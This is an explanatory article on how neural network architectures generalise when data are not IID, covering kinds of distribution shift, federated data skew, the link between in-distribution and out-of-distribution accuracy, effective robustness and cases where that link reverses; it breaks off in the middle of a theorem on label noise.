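# How neural network architectures generalise when data are not independent and identically distributed

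## What IID data are, how data depart from them, and how the accuracy gap is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on examples. Its architecture specifies which operations the function performs, in what order, and how they connect. Researchers usually compare architectures by their accuracy, the share of correct answers, on test examples that closely resemble the training examples. In practice this resemblance is often missing, for example when a hospital replaces its scanner or a company trains one model on photographs that never leave their owners' phones. Researchers who study generalisation without IID data measure how much accuracy a network then loses and how much this depends on its architecture.

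### The IID assumption

Data are IID, or independent and identically distributed, when every example is drawn separately from one fixed distribution. Here x is an input, such as a photograph, y is its label, such as "zebra", and P(x, y) is their joint distribution, which gives the probability of each pairing. "Identically distributed" means that the same P produces every example during training, testing and afterwards. "Independent" means that one example carries no information about which example comes next. A thousand frames from one video are not independent, so a researcher learns much less from them than from a thousand unrelated photographs.

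Under this assumption, the examples in a held-out test set are independent draws from P. If a model's true accuracy on P is a, it gets each example right with probability a, and its score on n examples has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). With 10,000 examples that is at most half a percentage point, so about 95% of such test sets would give a score within one point of a. This holds only if nobody picked the model for its score on those same examples. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the risk of picking a model that way to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. If there are enough weak archers, one of them will probably get lucky.

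Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether classifiers keep their accuracy on new data collected to match the original distribution. They built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that was long the main benchmark for image classifiers. The new photographs came from the same website and a similar period, and crowd workers filtered them under the original instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, of which sampling error explains about one. Tuning to the old test set probably does not explain the rest. It would have hurt the newest models most, because they were developed after years of repeated use of the same images, but the newer, more accurate models lost slightly less than the older ones. The most likely cause is a difference in distribution, since keeping only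 the easiest new images restored the original scores almost exactly. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, cite a later estimate that the drop shrinks to 3.6 points after correcting for statistical bias in the selection of the new images.

Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution in use. Expected error under Q equals expected error under P plus the difference between the two errors, which no amount of test data from P can measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore classifies error under shift as a property of the deployment. For chatbots, Q is hard even to define, because a user's next message depends on the model's last reply and on the interface design. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that writing down a distribution over conversations gives no evidence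 that future conversations will follow it.

### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y), where the vertical bar means "given". *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines three kinds of shift by which factor changes and which stays fixed.

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
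| Covariate shift | P(x), the inputs | P(y \| x) | An app that learned animals from daytime photographs receives night-time ones; a fox is still a fox. |
| Label shift | P(y), the frequency of each label | P(x \| y) | Influenza causes the same symptoms in July as in January, but far fewer patients have it. |
| Concept shift | P(y \| x), the right label for a given input | P(x) | After ten years of inflation, the rent that once counted as "expensive" counts as "cheap". |

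Label shift is also called "prior probability shift", and concept shift "concept drift". *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that concept shift can arise when people define classes relative to a frame of reference, as in the rent example.

In subpopulation shift, the data are a mixture of groups whose proportions change between training and test. It can fall under more than one category in the table. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) defines the training distribution as a weighted sum, Σ q(d) P(x, y | d), where q(d) is the weight of group, or "domain", d. The test distribution has the same groups with different weights. For example, a speech recogniser might be trained mostly on young speakers and then used mostly by old ones. If the test groups had no weight in training, as when a model is used at a hospital that supplied no training data, the problem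 is called domain generalisation.

Covariate shift can make a network less accurate even though the right answer for each input stays the same. The network learns answers only where it has training data, and it can get them right there for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of tortoises and sea turtles. People usually photograph turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so the background predicts the label well, but not for a turtle on a beach. The background is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training distribution but not, or not in the same way, elsewhere.

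What an engineer can repair also depends on the kind of shift. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied systems that may decline to answer, including a classifier of user requests. Under a label shift in which requests outside the classifier's categories rose to 30% of traffic, precision fell to 0.753. Reweighting the data to the true new frequencies restored precision to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Changes in P(y | x) were harder to repair. At a severity of 5%, recalibration on freshly labelled data roughly halved the share of requests answered, and at 10% the recalibrated system answered none.

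### Shifted test data and skewed training partitions

Two groups of researchers use "non-IID" to describe different experiments. In work on shifted test data, a model is trained on one shuffled pool of examples and tested on data from a different distribution. In work on skewed training partitions, several devices or sites each hold an unrepresentative part of the training data and train a shared model without pooling their data. One method is federated averaging, in which a server averages the weights that the sites send back.

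Hsieh, Phanishayee and colleagues (2020) illustrate such skew with photographs of mammals in *The Non-IID Data Quagmire of Decentralized Machine Learning*. After adjusting for the number of pictures from each continent, they found that 92% of kangaroo pictures came from Oceania and 72% of zebra pictures came from Africa. In their main experiments, they divided CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, among five sites with two classes each, and tested the shared model on the full CIFAR-10 validation set. The five sites' combined data have the same distribution as the test data, so the loss of accuracy comes from the training process, in which each site moves the weights towards values that suit its own two classes.

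A result in one setting therefore need not hold in the other, as batch normalisation shows. This component rescales the signals inside a network using the average and spread of the current batch of examples. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested the network VGG-19 with and without it on photographs degraded by noise, blur and similar corruptions. The version with batch normalisation made fewer errors, scoring 81.6 against 88.9 on a scale where the older network AlexNet scores 100. Its error on clean images was also lower, 25.8% against 27.6%. On skewed partitions, however, Hsieh and colleagues found that every network they tried with batch normalisation lost accuracy, even when the sites exchanged every update, because a batch from one site misrepresents the data at the others. This problem does not arise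 when the training data are pooled and shuffled. Good performance on blurred photographs also does not indicate how accurate a network will remain after its weights are averaged with those from a site that holds different classes.

### Model families and how researchers choose among them

A model family is a group of architectures that share their main operation or block structure. Four families recur in the experiments on images.

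Convolutional networks slide filters across the image, using the same weights at every position. Each filter covers only a small neighbourhood, so the network stacks layers to detect larger patterns. AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet are convolutional networks.

Transformers split an image into square patches and a text into fragments of words. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each piece with information from all the others, in proportions that the network computes separately for each input. The standard transformer for images is the vision transformer, or ViT.

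MLP-Mixers also start from patches, but they alternate two small fully connected networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) instead of using attention or sliding filters. One network mixes information across patches, and the other mixes the features within each patch. The mixing weights stay fixed after training.

Hybrid architectures combine convolution and attention. A common design puts convolutions in the early layers, where fine local detail matters, and attention in the later ones.

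An architecture from any family can also be sparse. Sparsity is the share of a network's weights that are fixed at zero, so a network at 90% sparsity uses one weight in ten. A network with no weights fixed at zero is dense. Engineers usually make a sparse network by pruning, which removes weights from a dense one.

Researchers have mostly chosen architectures by comparing benchmark scores. A team proposes a design, trains it on a standard dataset and publishes its accuracy on the shared test set, and others adopt whatever scores highest. Neural architecture search (NAS) automates this process. A program draws candidates from a defined set, trains them or estimates how well they would do, and keeps the best by validation accuracy. By 2019 an automated design, PNASNet, led the ImageNet ranking that Recht and colleagues compiled, with 82.9% accuracy, and another, NASNet, was fourth with 82.5%.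 Both scored 72.2% on the rebuilt test set. Researchers and search programs normally select for in-distribution (ID) accuracy, meaning accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. They don't consider out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, meaning accuracy on data from a different distribution, unless someone adds it to the selection criteria.

### The main test sets

Most OOD results for images come from five variants of ImageNet and two collections of datasets.

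- ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich, applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five severities, to the ordinary validation photographs.
- ImageNet-R, by Hendrycks and colleagues, holds 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
- For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 7,500 unmodified photographs that ResNet-50 networks misclassify and people get right about 90% of the time.
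- ImageNet-Sketch, by Wang and colleagues, has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-D, which Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, made with an image generator, shows objects from 113 classes with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials, in 4,835 pictures.
- WILDS brings together ten datasets with shifts from real applications, such as tissue slides from a new hospital or wildlife photographs from new cameras.
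- DomainBed, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, packages seven image datasets that each span several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches; the experimenter trains on all domains but one and tests on the last.

Some of these sets were deliberately made hard. For ImageNet-D, Zhang and colleagues kept only images that all four of their reference models misclassified. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, had scored about 94% or better on the unfiltered pool. A low score on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-D therefore measures performance on images chosen because models failed on them, and does not predict accuracy on unusual photographs in general. WILDS has a milder version of the same bias, because Koh and colleagues left out real shifts that caused no appreciable drop in performance.

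### Measuring the gap

For shifted test data, the accuracy gap is in-distribution (ID) accuracy minus out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. For skewed training partitions, it is the accuracy of a model trained on the pooled data minus the accuracy of a model trained on the partitions. Both gaps are in percentage points.

A weakness of the first definition is that the two test sets may differ in difficulty. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that counts wheat heads, trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the test fields, the task is harder there for any model, and the gap overstates the harm from the shift. They therefore trained a comparison model where they had enough data. For wheat, they trained it on a mixture of images from both regions and tested both models on the same North American images. The comparison model scored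 63.3% and the European one 49.6%. Harder test images cannot explain this 13.7-point difference. The gap for skewed partitions avoids the problem because the test set never changes. Hsieh and colleagues measured that gap against training on randomly divided data with every update shared, which is close to pooled training. They found losses of 3 to 74 points in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Two of the same training methods lost less than 4 points on mammal photographs divided by continent, where most classes occur at every site.

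The relative drop divides the gap by ID accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a relative drop of 25%. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. It matters most under subpopulation shift, because an average can hide poor accuracy on a group that is rare in the test data but common in some uses of the model. On the WILDS dataset of online comments, a standard model for flagging toxic comments averaged 92.2% accuracy but reached only 56.0% on the worst demographic group.

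A smaller gap or relative drop does not always mean that a model will do better on shifted data. Hendrycks and colleagues used ImageNet-R to compare an ordinary ResNet-50 with one that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on images with tiny worst-case changes to their pixels.

| Network | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 points | 60.8% |
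| With adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | 43.5 points | 58.1% |

The adversarially trained network does better on both measures of loss but classifies fewer renditions correctly. Its gap is small because its ID accuracy fell by 17.2 points while its OOD accuracy fell by 4.7. In the extreme case, a model that guesses at random on balanced classes has no gap.

Someone choosing between the two networks for use on renditions should take the ordinary one. For a researcher who wants to know what makes networks robust, OOD accuracy alone is also misleading, since a model may score higher under shift only because it is more accurate in general. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) imagine one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%, and call the first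 more robust despite its lower final score. They propose measuring effective robustness, which is how far a model's OOD accuracy exceeds what its ID accuracy predicts from the trend across other models.

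## How accuracy on IID data predicts accuracy under shift

Effective robustness is only meaningful if there is a trend to compare a model with. Miller, Taori and colleagues looked for such trends on several image tasks in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). On most of them, a model's ID accuracy predicted its OOD accuracy very closely, and knowing its architecture barely improved the prediction. Earlier theory gave little reason to expect this, because the standard theorems only bound the difference between the two accuracies by a distance between the two distributions. When the distributions are far apart, two models with equal ID accuracy could differ widely in OOD accuracy and still satisfy the bound.

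### The experiments and the correlations

Miller and colleagues trained about 3,000 models and tested each on held-out data from its training distribution and on data from a shifted one. They plotted the two accuracies against each other, with one point per model. Counting snapshots saved during training, they made about 100,000 evaluations. Most of the neural networks were convolutional, including some found by neural architecture search, but some were vision transformers. The study also included much older methods, such as logistic regression, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by looking up the most similar training images.

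The table gives the linear fit for some of their shifts. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, so it equals 1 when every point lies on the line. The accuracies are on the probit scale, which the next subsection explains.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
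| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test set of Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| Rendered household objects (the task is to find their position and orientation) | The same objects on new background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Photographs from new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
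| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | Photographs from new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The wildlife results are noisier partly because many species have ten or fewer test images.

Changing a model's size, regularisation, learning rate, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line, but not off it. For example, a ResNet trained on 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images is less accurate on both test sets, by about the amounts the line predicts. On several of these shifts, nearest-neighbour classifiers and deep convolutional networks follow the same line, even though they compute their answers in very different ways.

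### The probit scale and effective robustness

Accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line on ordinary axes can only describe part of the range. The probit transform stretches the range to run from minus to plus infinity. It is the inverse of Φ, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has a probit of about 1, and 97.7% has a probit of about 2. Equal steps on this scale therefore correspond to smaller gains in accuracy near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. For ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues found that R² rose from 0.98 on ordinary axes to 1.0, after rounding, on probit axes. Taori and colleagues used the logit, log(a/(1 − a)) for accuracy a, which works about as well.

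Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f),

where β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with ID accuracy x. On the probit scale, β(x) = Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(x) + offset). The calculation has four steps.

1. Collect baseline models that share a training set and have had no special treatment for robustness. For ImageNet, Taori and colleagues used 78.
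2. Convert the ID and OOD accuracies of these models to probits and fit a straight line.
3. Take the probit of the new model's ID accuracy, read the predicted OOD probit off the line, and convert it back to an accuracy with Φ.
4. Subtract this prediction from the new model's actual OOD accuracy.

Suppose that the fitted line is probit(OOD) = 0.9 × probit(ID) − 0.5, and that two models lie exactly on it.

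| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Probit of ID accuracy | 0.842 | 1.282 |
| 0.9 × probit − 0.5 | 0.257 | 0.653 |
| OOD accuracy | 60.2% | 74.3% |
| Accuracy gap | 19.8 points | 15.7 points |
| Effective robustness | 0 | 0 |

Model B's gap is about four points smaller than model A's. On this line, any change that raised model A's ID accuracy to 90%, such as more training data of the same kind, would shrink its gap just as much, so the difference does not by itself show that model B's architecture copes better with the shift. By contrast, a model with 80% ID accuracy and 65% OOD accuracy would have an effective robustness of 4.8 points.

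A model with positive effective robustness may still not be useful. Suppose the task has ten classes and someone changes model A to guess at random on half of the images. Its ID accuracy falls to 45% and its OOD accuracy to about 35%. The line predicts 27% OOD accuracy for a model with 45% ID accuracy, so this much worse model has an effective robustness of about 8 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a treatment causes in the same model. They found the same problem in a real test, which scores each model on its worst frame from a short stretch of video. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points on average.

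Effective robustness is also specific to each shift. Among models outside the baseline, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

### Where the line fails

The clearest exception that Miller and colleagues report is Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset in which a model has to detect tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. The R² between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.40, and it was still 0.39 after averaging each model over ten training runs, so chance variation between runs does not explain the scatter. Randomly varying the colours of the training images, to imitate differences in staining between hospitals, raised R² to 0.77.

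Part of the scatter may come from test examples that are not independent, since the 85,054 OOD test patches come from only ten slides. To test the effect of such dependence, Miller and colleagues built test sets of 10,000 images from altered copies of a few CIFAR originals. The fit was poor with one or two originals per class, and R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as the number of originals grew.

ID scores can also be misleading when test images nearly repeat training images. An early version of the wildlife dataset divided photographs at random between training and ID test sets. The cameras take photographs in bursts, so some test images were near-copies of training images. On this version, pretrained networks had almost the same high ID scores but very different OOD scores. Dividing the photographs by date made the correlation between ID and OOD scores much stronger.

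On CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C, how well a line fits depends on the corruption. The fit is close for fog and brightness changes, but random pixel noise gives an R² of only 0.44. On ImageNet-A, the line bends because its makers used ResNet-50 to filter the images. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. Among the most accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. On some other datasets the correlation is negative, as the next section describes.

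### A Gaussian model of the line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model in which a line appears. There are two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean yμ and the same variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier with weights w predicts the sign of w·x. It is right when y(w·x) is positive, and this quantity is normally distributed with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖σ. Its accuracy is therefore Φ(w·μ / (‖w‖σ)), so

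probit(ID) = w·μ / (‖w‖σ).

The shift changes the mean from μ to aμ + bΔ and the standard deviation from σ to cσ. Here a, b and c are fixed positive numbers, and Δ is a random direction of length 1. Putting these into the same formula gives

probit(OOD) = (a/c) × probit(ID) + (b/(cσ)) × (w·Δ / ‖w‖).

The first term is a straight line with slope a/c, the same for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers, but it is small when d is large, because a random direction in d dimensions typically has a component of only about 1/√d along any fixed direction. In the simulation by Miller and colleagues, with d = 100,000, the second term is about 0.05 probits, or at most two percentage points of accuracy.

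This argument requires w to be independent of Δ, which holds for any classifier trained only on the original distribution. If an adversary chooses Δ after seeing the classifier, the second term can be large. Pretraining on other data can also break the independence, because those data may contain information about the shift. The model can then lie above the line.

A change in covariance, meaning the pattern of noise across directions, breaks the line in another way. Let the original noise have a covariance matrix Σ with more variance in some directions than in others, and let the shift add noise of variance s² equally in all directions. Then

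(probit(ID) / probit(OOD))² = 1 + s²‖w‖² / (wᵀΣw).

The right-hand side now depends on w, so different classifiers lose different amounts. One of the simulations uses 490 noisy features with noise variance 0.5 and ten quiet ones with variance 0.005, and the shift adds 0.125 to each variance. This multiplies the variance of the noisy features by 1.25 and that of the quiet ones by 26. Suppose two classifiers both have 90% ID accuracy, but one relies only on the noisy features and the other only on the quiet ones. By the formula, the first falls to about 87% and the second to about 60%.

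Miller and colleagues tested this explanation on CIFAR-10. They replaced the random pixel noise, which is equally strong in all directions, with noise that has the same covariance as the images. R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93, which is good evidence that covariance matters for that corruption. However, the theory covers only linear classifiers on artificial data, and it cannot be used to predict which real shifts will produce a line.

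### What the line implies for choosing an architecture

If the line holds for the shifts a model will encounter, the model with the highest ID accuracy should also have the highest OOD accuracy, so one can choose an architecture by ID accuracy alone. Miller and colleagues point out that researchers who want to shrink the gap between the two should then look beyond architecture, for instance to pretraining data.

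A high R² is less helpful for choosing between models that are nearly equal. The CIFAR-10 models range so widely, from simple classifiers on raw pixels to modern networks, that small departures from the line hardly affect R². These departures can still reverse the order of two good models or, as with PNASNet and NASNet on ImageNet-V2, erase the difference between them. Automated search often compares models this close, and *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025), which ranked 3,000 searched transformers, found a weaker relation between IID and OOD accuracy. Checking for a line normally requires labelled OOD data, although agreement between models on unlabelled data can partly replace the labels.

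### Models above the line and the role of training data

Among the most accurate ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues tested, the main exceptions to the trend had been trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet set. Their effective robustness was small, at 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 for networks trained on a billion Instagram images. A large training set was not enough by itself, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored −0.23. Training on random fractions of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

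CLIP was further above the line. Miller and colleagues tested two CLIP models, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They did not train either model on ImageNet, but classified each photograph by matching it to written descriptions of the classes. Both models were well above the line on all the ImageNet shifts. On satellite images, however, CLIP models with a newly trained last layer stayed close to the line for other models. Miller and colleagues suggest that CLIP's web training images include far fewer satellite views than everyday objects.

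CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways, so its position above the line could have several causes. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) ruled out the size of the training set, the use of captions and CLIP's training objective, but found that changing the source of the images had a substantial effect. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) also found models above the ImageNet line after pretraining on LAION, a collection of captioned web images.

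This leaves open whether a network learns something general from diverse data or the data just include images like those in the test. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images most similar to the test sets, and CLIP lost little accuracy. But Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues found in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were still renditions, such as drawings and paintings. They therefore trained the same vision transformer on different selections of 57 million LAION images. The accuracies below are averages over test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

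| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When the training data contained no renditions, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, and most of the apparent robustness to them disappeared. Effective robustness on unusual photographs stayed about the same. The experiment doesn't show whether that robustness also comes from similar images in the training data.

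### Models trained on web-scale data

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly finds that the relation still holds in models trained on web-scale data, with a separate trend for each training set. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared losses instead of accuracies across more than 6,000 language model checkpoints. Loss is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct text. The losses on two datasets, L₁ and L₂, followed the curve L₂ = K(L₁ − E₁)^κ + E₂, where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach and K and κ are fitted numbers.

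Changing the training data moved this curve substantially, while changing the architecture hardly moved it. The architectures compared were transformers, such as Llama, and a state-space model called Mamba, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary instead of using attention. The table compares models with about 420 million weights, each trained on 8 billion tokens (fragments of text).

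| Training text | Architecture | Average validation loss | Average loss on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |

With the same training text, the two architectures differ by at most 0.16 on the test tasks, whereas changing the text makes a difference of up to 0.87. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest validation loss but do much worse on the test tasks than those trained on FineWeb-Edu, so validation loss is a poor predictor of test performance across training sets. These models are very small by current standards, and the test tasks are not shifted versions of the validation data, so the result supports the line more by analogy than by direct test.

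*CNS-Bench* (2025) gives more direct evidence from image classifiers, which it tested on generated images with a gradually increasing disturbance. Larger models had higher OOD accuracy, but their ID accuracy explained all of the improvement. Consistent with the earlier work on training data, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found different trends for CLIP models trained on LAION and on WIT, another web collection, and neither source was better for every kind of visual change. For language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats the link between ID and OOD performance as so well established that it subtracts the effect of ID performance before comparing OOD results.

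It is harder to say which test data are OOD for models trained on web-scale data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that web data already contain the kinds of blur and noise in ImageNet-C, so a high score on ImageNet-C may only reflect familiarity with them. They designed six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. These were considerably harder for current models, although the best models still matched or beat the best human observers.

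*CLIMP* (2026) disputes that architecture plays a minor role. It replaced CLIP's transformers with Mamba networks, and the best version averaged 35.2% on five ImageNet variants, 2.0 points above the best transformer. However, at least 1.6 of those 2.0 points come from ImageNet-O alone, and the transformer was ahead on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The Mamba versions also led by about three points on ImageNet-V2, where OOD accuracy follows ID accuracy almost exactly, so some of their advantage is probably higher accuracy in general. *CLIMP* compares raw OOD accuracies, which cannot separate higher general accuracy from greater robustness to shift.

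Other measures of robustness need not improve with accuracy. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) counted how often small changes to an image alter the answers of models that take both images and text. In three model families, larger models were more accurate but changed their answers at least as often. This is compatible with the line, because a changed answer can also go from wrong to right. *TS-Fault* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the idea that better models also do better under shift. Three large pretrained forecasting models were among the stronger of the 21 it tested on clean data, but had the three highest errors when faults disrupted the structure of the series.

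## When higher IID accuracy goes with lower accuracy under shift

Models that rely most on a spurious feature can have the highest ID accuracy and the lowest OOD accuracy. Researchers have found this inverse pattern on several real datasets. It can also occur in part of a test set even when the results for the whole set follow the positive line described in the previous section.

### How a spurious feature reverses the relation

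Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on photographs in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. Suppose that judging by the animal's shape is right for 75% of photographs everywhere, while judging by the background is right for 95% in the training distribution but only 10% in a reversed slice of the OOD data, where most of the cows stand on sand.

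If a model goes by the background for a random share p of photographs and by shape for the rest, its accuracies in percent are

ID accuracy = 75 + 20p, and accuracy on the reversed slice = 75 − 65p.

The last two columns of the table assume that the OOD data outside the slice resemble the training data.

| Share p judged by background | ID accuracy | Accuracy on the reversed slice | OOD accuracy if the slice is 10% of OOD data | OOD accuracy if the slice is 30% of OOD data |
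|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 42.5% | 80.8% | 72.3% |
| 1 | 95% | 10% | 86.5% | 69.5% |

When the slice makes up 10% of the OOD data, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy, and a plot of these models would show an ordinary positive line. The plot would not show that accuracy on the slice had fallen by 65 points. OOD accuracy falls as p rises only when the slice makes up more than 23.5% of the OOD data, because the background is then right less often, on average, than the shape.

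### Inverse correlations on real datasets

Miller and colleagues found that ID and OOD accuracy fell along a line on other datasets but were widely scattered on Camelyon17, the tumour-detection dataset. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found an inverse trend within that scatter. They took ten DenseNets that differed only in their random seed, froze all layers but the last, and retrained each network's last layer with ten new seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy, although the range of ID accuracies was narrow.

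To widen the range, they also trained 24 copies of the last layer at a time, with an extra loss term that penalises copies whose answers are sensitive to the same features and so pushes them towards different ones. The inverse trend then became obvious. For some networks, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, so the version with the best OOD accuracy did not have the best ID accuracy.

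The trend disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted their results as earlier researchers had. They kept only the ordinary classifiers that had trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot. The plot showed a vertical band of models with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. Holding training time constant had removed most of the variation that produced the trend, and differences between the networks hid the rest.

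Choosing models by ID accuracy has a similar effect. In one benchmark that Teney and colleagues criticise, every method reached 98–99% ID accuracy, and the researchers who built it reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. But they had tuned every method for ID accuracy, so they saw no models that had lost some ID accuracy. Teney and colleagues make the same objection to a comparison of image architectures that included only the models with the best ID accuracy. Testing more architectures may not help, because different architectures trained in the same way often learn similar features.

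In further experiments with standard training methods, they found inverse correlations to varying extents on four of five other datasets. The trade-off was clear on Waterbirds, where the background is a spurious feature, and on WildTime-arXiv, a collection of research papers. On both, stopping each training run at its best ID accuracy gave a different model from stopping at its best OOD accuracy. They also found the pattern in other researchers' published results, including results on three benchmarks for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Question-answering results from those other researchers, which involved milder shifts, showed a positive correlation.

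Teney and colleagues prove that this can happen even in linear regression. If the relation between a spurious feature and the target changes enough, adding that feature to the model lowers its ID loss and raises its OOD loss.

The Camelyon17 experiment is evidence of a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy among versions of one network that differ only in their last layer. It does not show that architectures with higher ID accuracy do worse under shift. The trade-off is also not a fixed property of the dataset, since methods that use extra knowledge about the task beat all of these models on both measures. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how often inverse correlations occur.

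### Label noise and nuisance features

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong labels in the training data can turn a positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy into a negative one. Their first experiment used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a spurious feature. The network had to decide whether a digit was below five. They flipped some training labels at random, trained small networks to fit every label, and tested them on correctly labelled digits whose colour was less closely tied to the label than in training. The correlation was positive when few labels were flipped and negative when many were.

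Their second experiment used satellite images in which the region was a spurious feature. They trained more than 400 ResNet and DenseNet networks of different depths and widths.

| Training labels | Do the networks fit every training label? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy, with probability 0.5 | Yes | Negative |
| Noisy, with probability 0.5 | No, because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller width | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

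On these data, the spurious feature reversed the correlation only when the networks also memorised wrong labels. The labels were far noisier than those in a carefully labelled dataset, so the experiment shows that the reversal is possible but not that it is common.

Sanyal and colleagues explain the effect with a linear classifier. A few signal features determine the true label, and the many others, which they call nuisance features, are irrelevant to it. The classifier computes a score, the weighted sum of all the features, and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. Because the signal features point to the true label, the classifier can only memorise a wrong one by giving weight to nuisance features. These weights reduce accuracy on ID data only slightly, but a shift that moves many nuisance features at once can change the score a lot.

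Their theorem puts a lower bound on the resulting error. Let n be the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses. The theorem has three conditions:

1. Each nuisance weight has a size between τ and M.
2. The average shift works against the classifier, lowering the score by at least γ per unit of nuisance weight. The total push is then at least τγn.
3. The largest positive score, C, is no greater than τγn.

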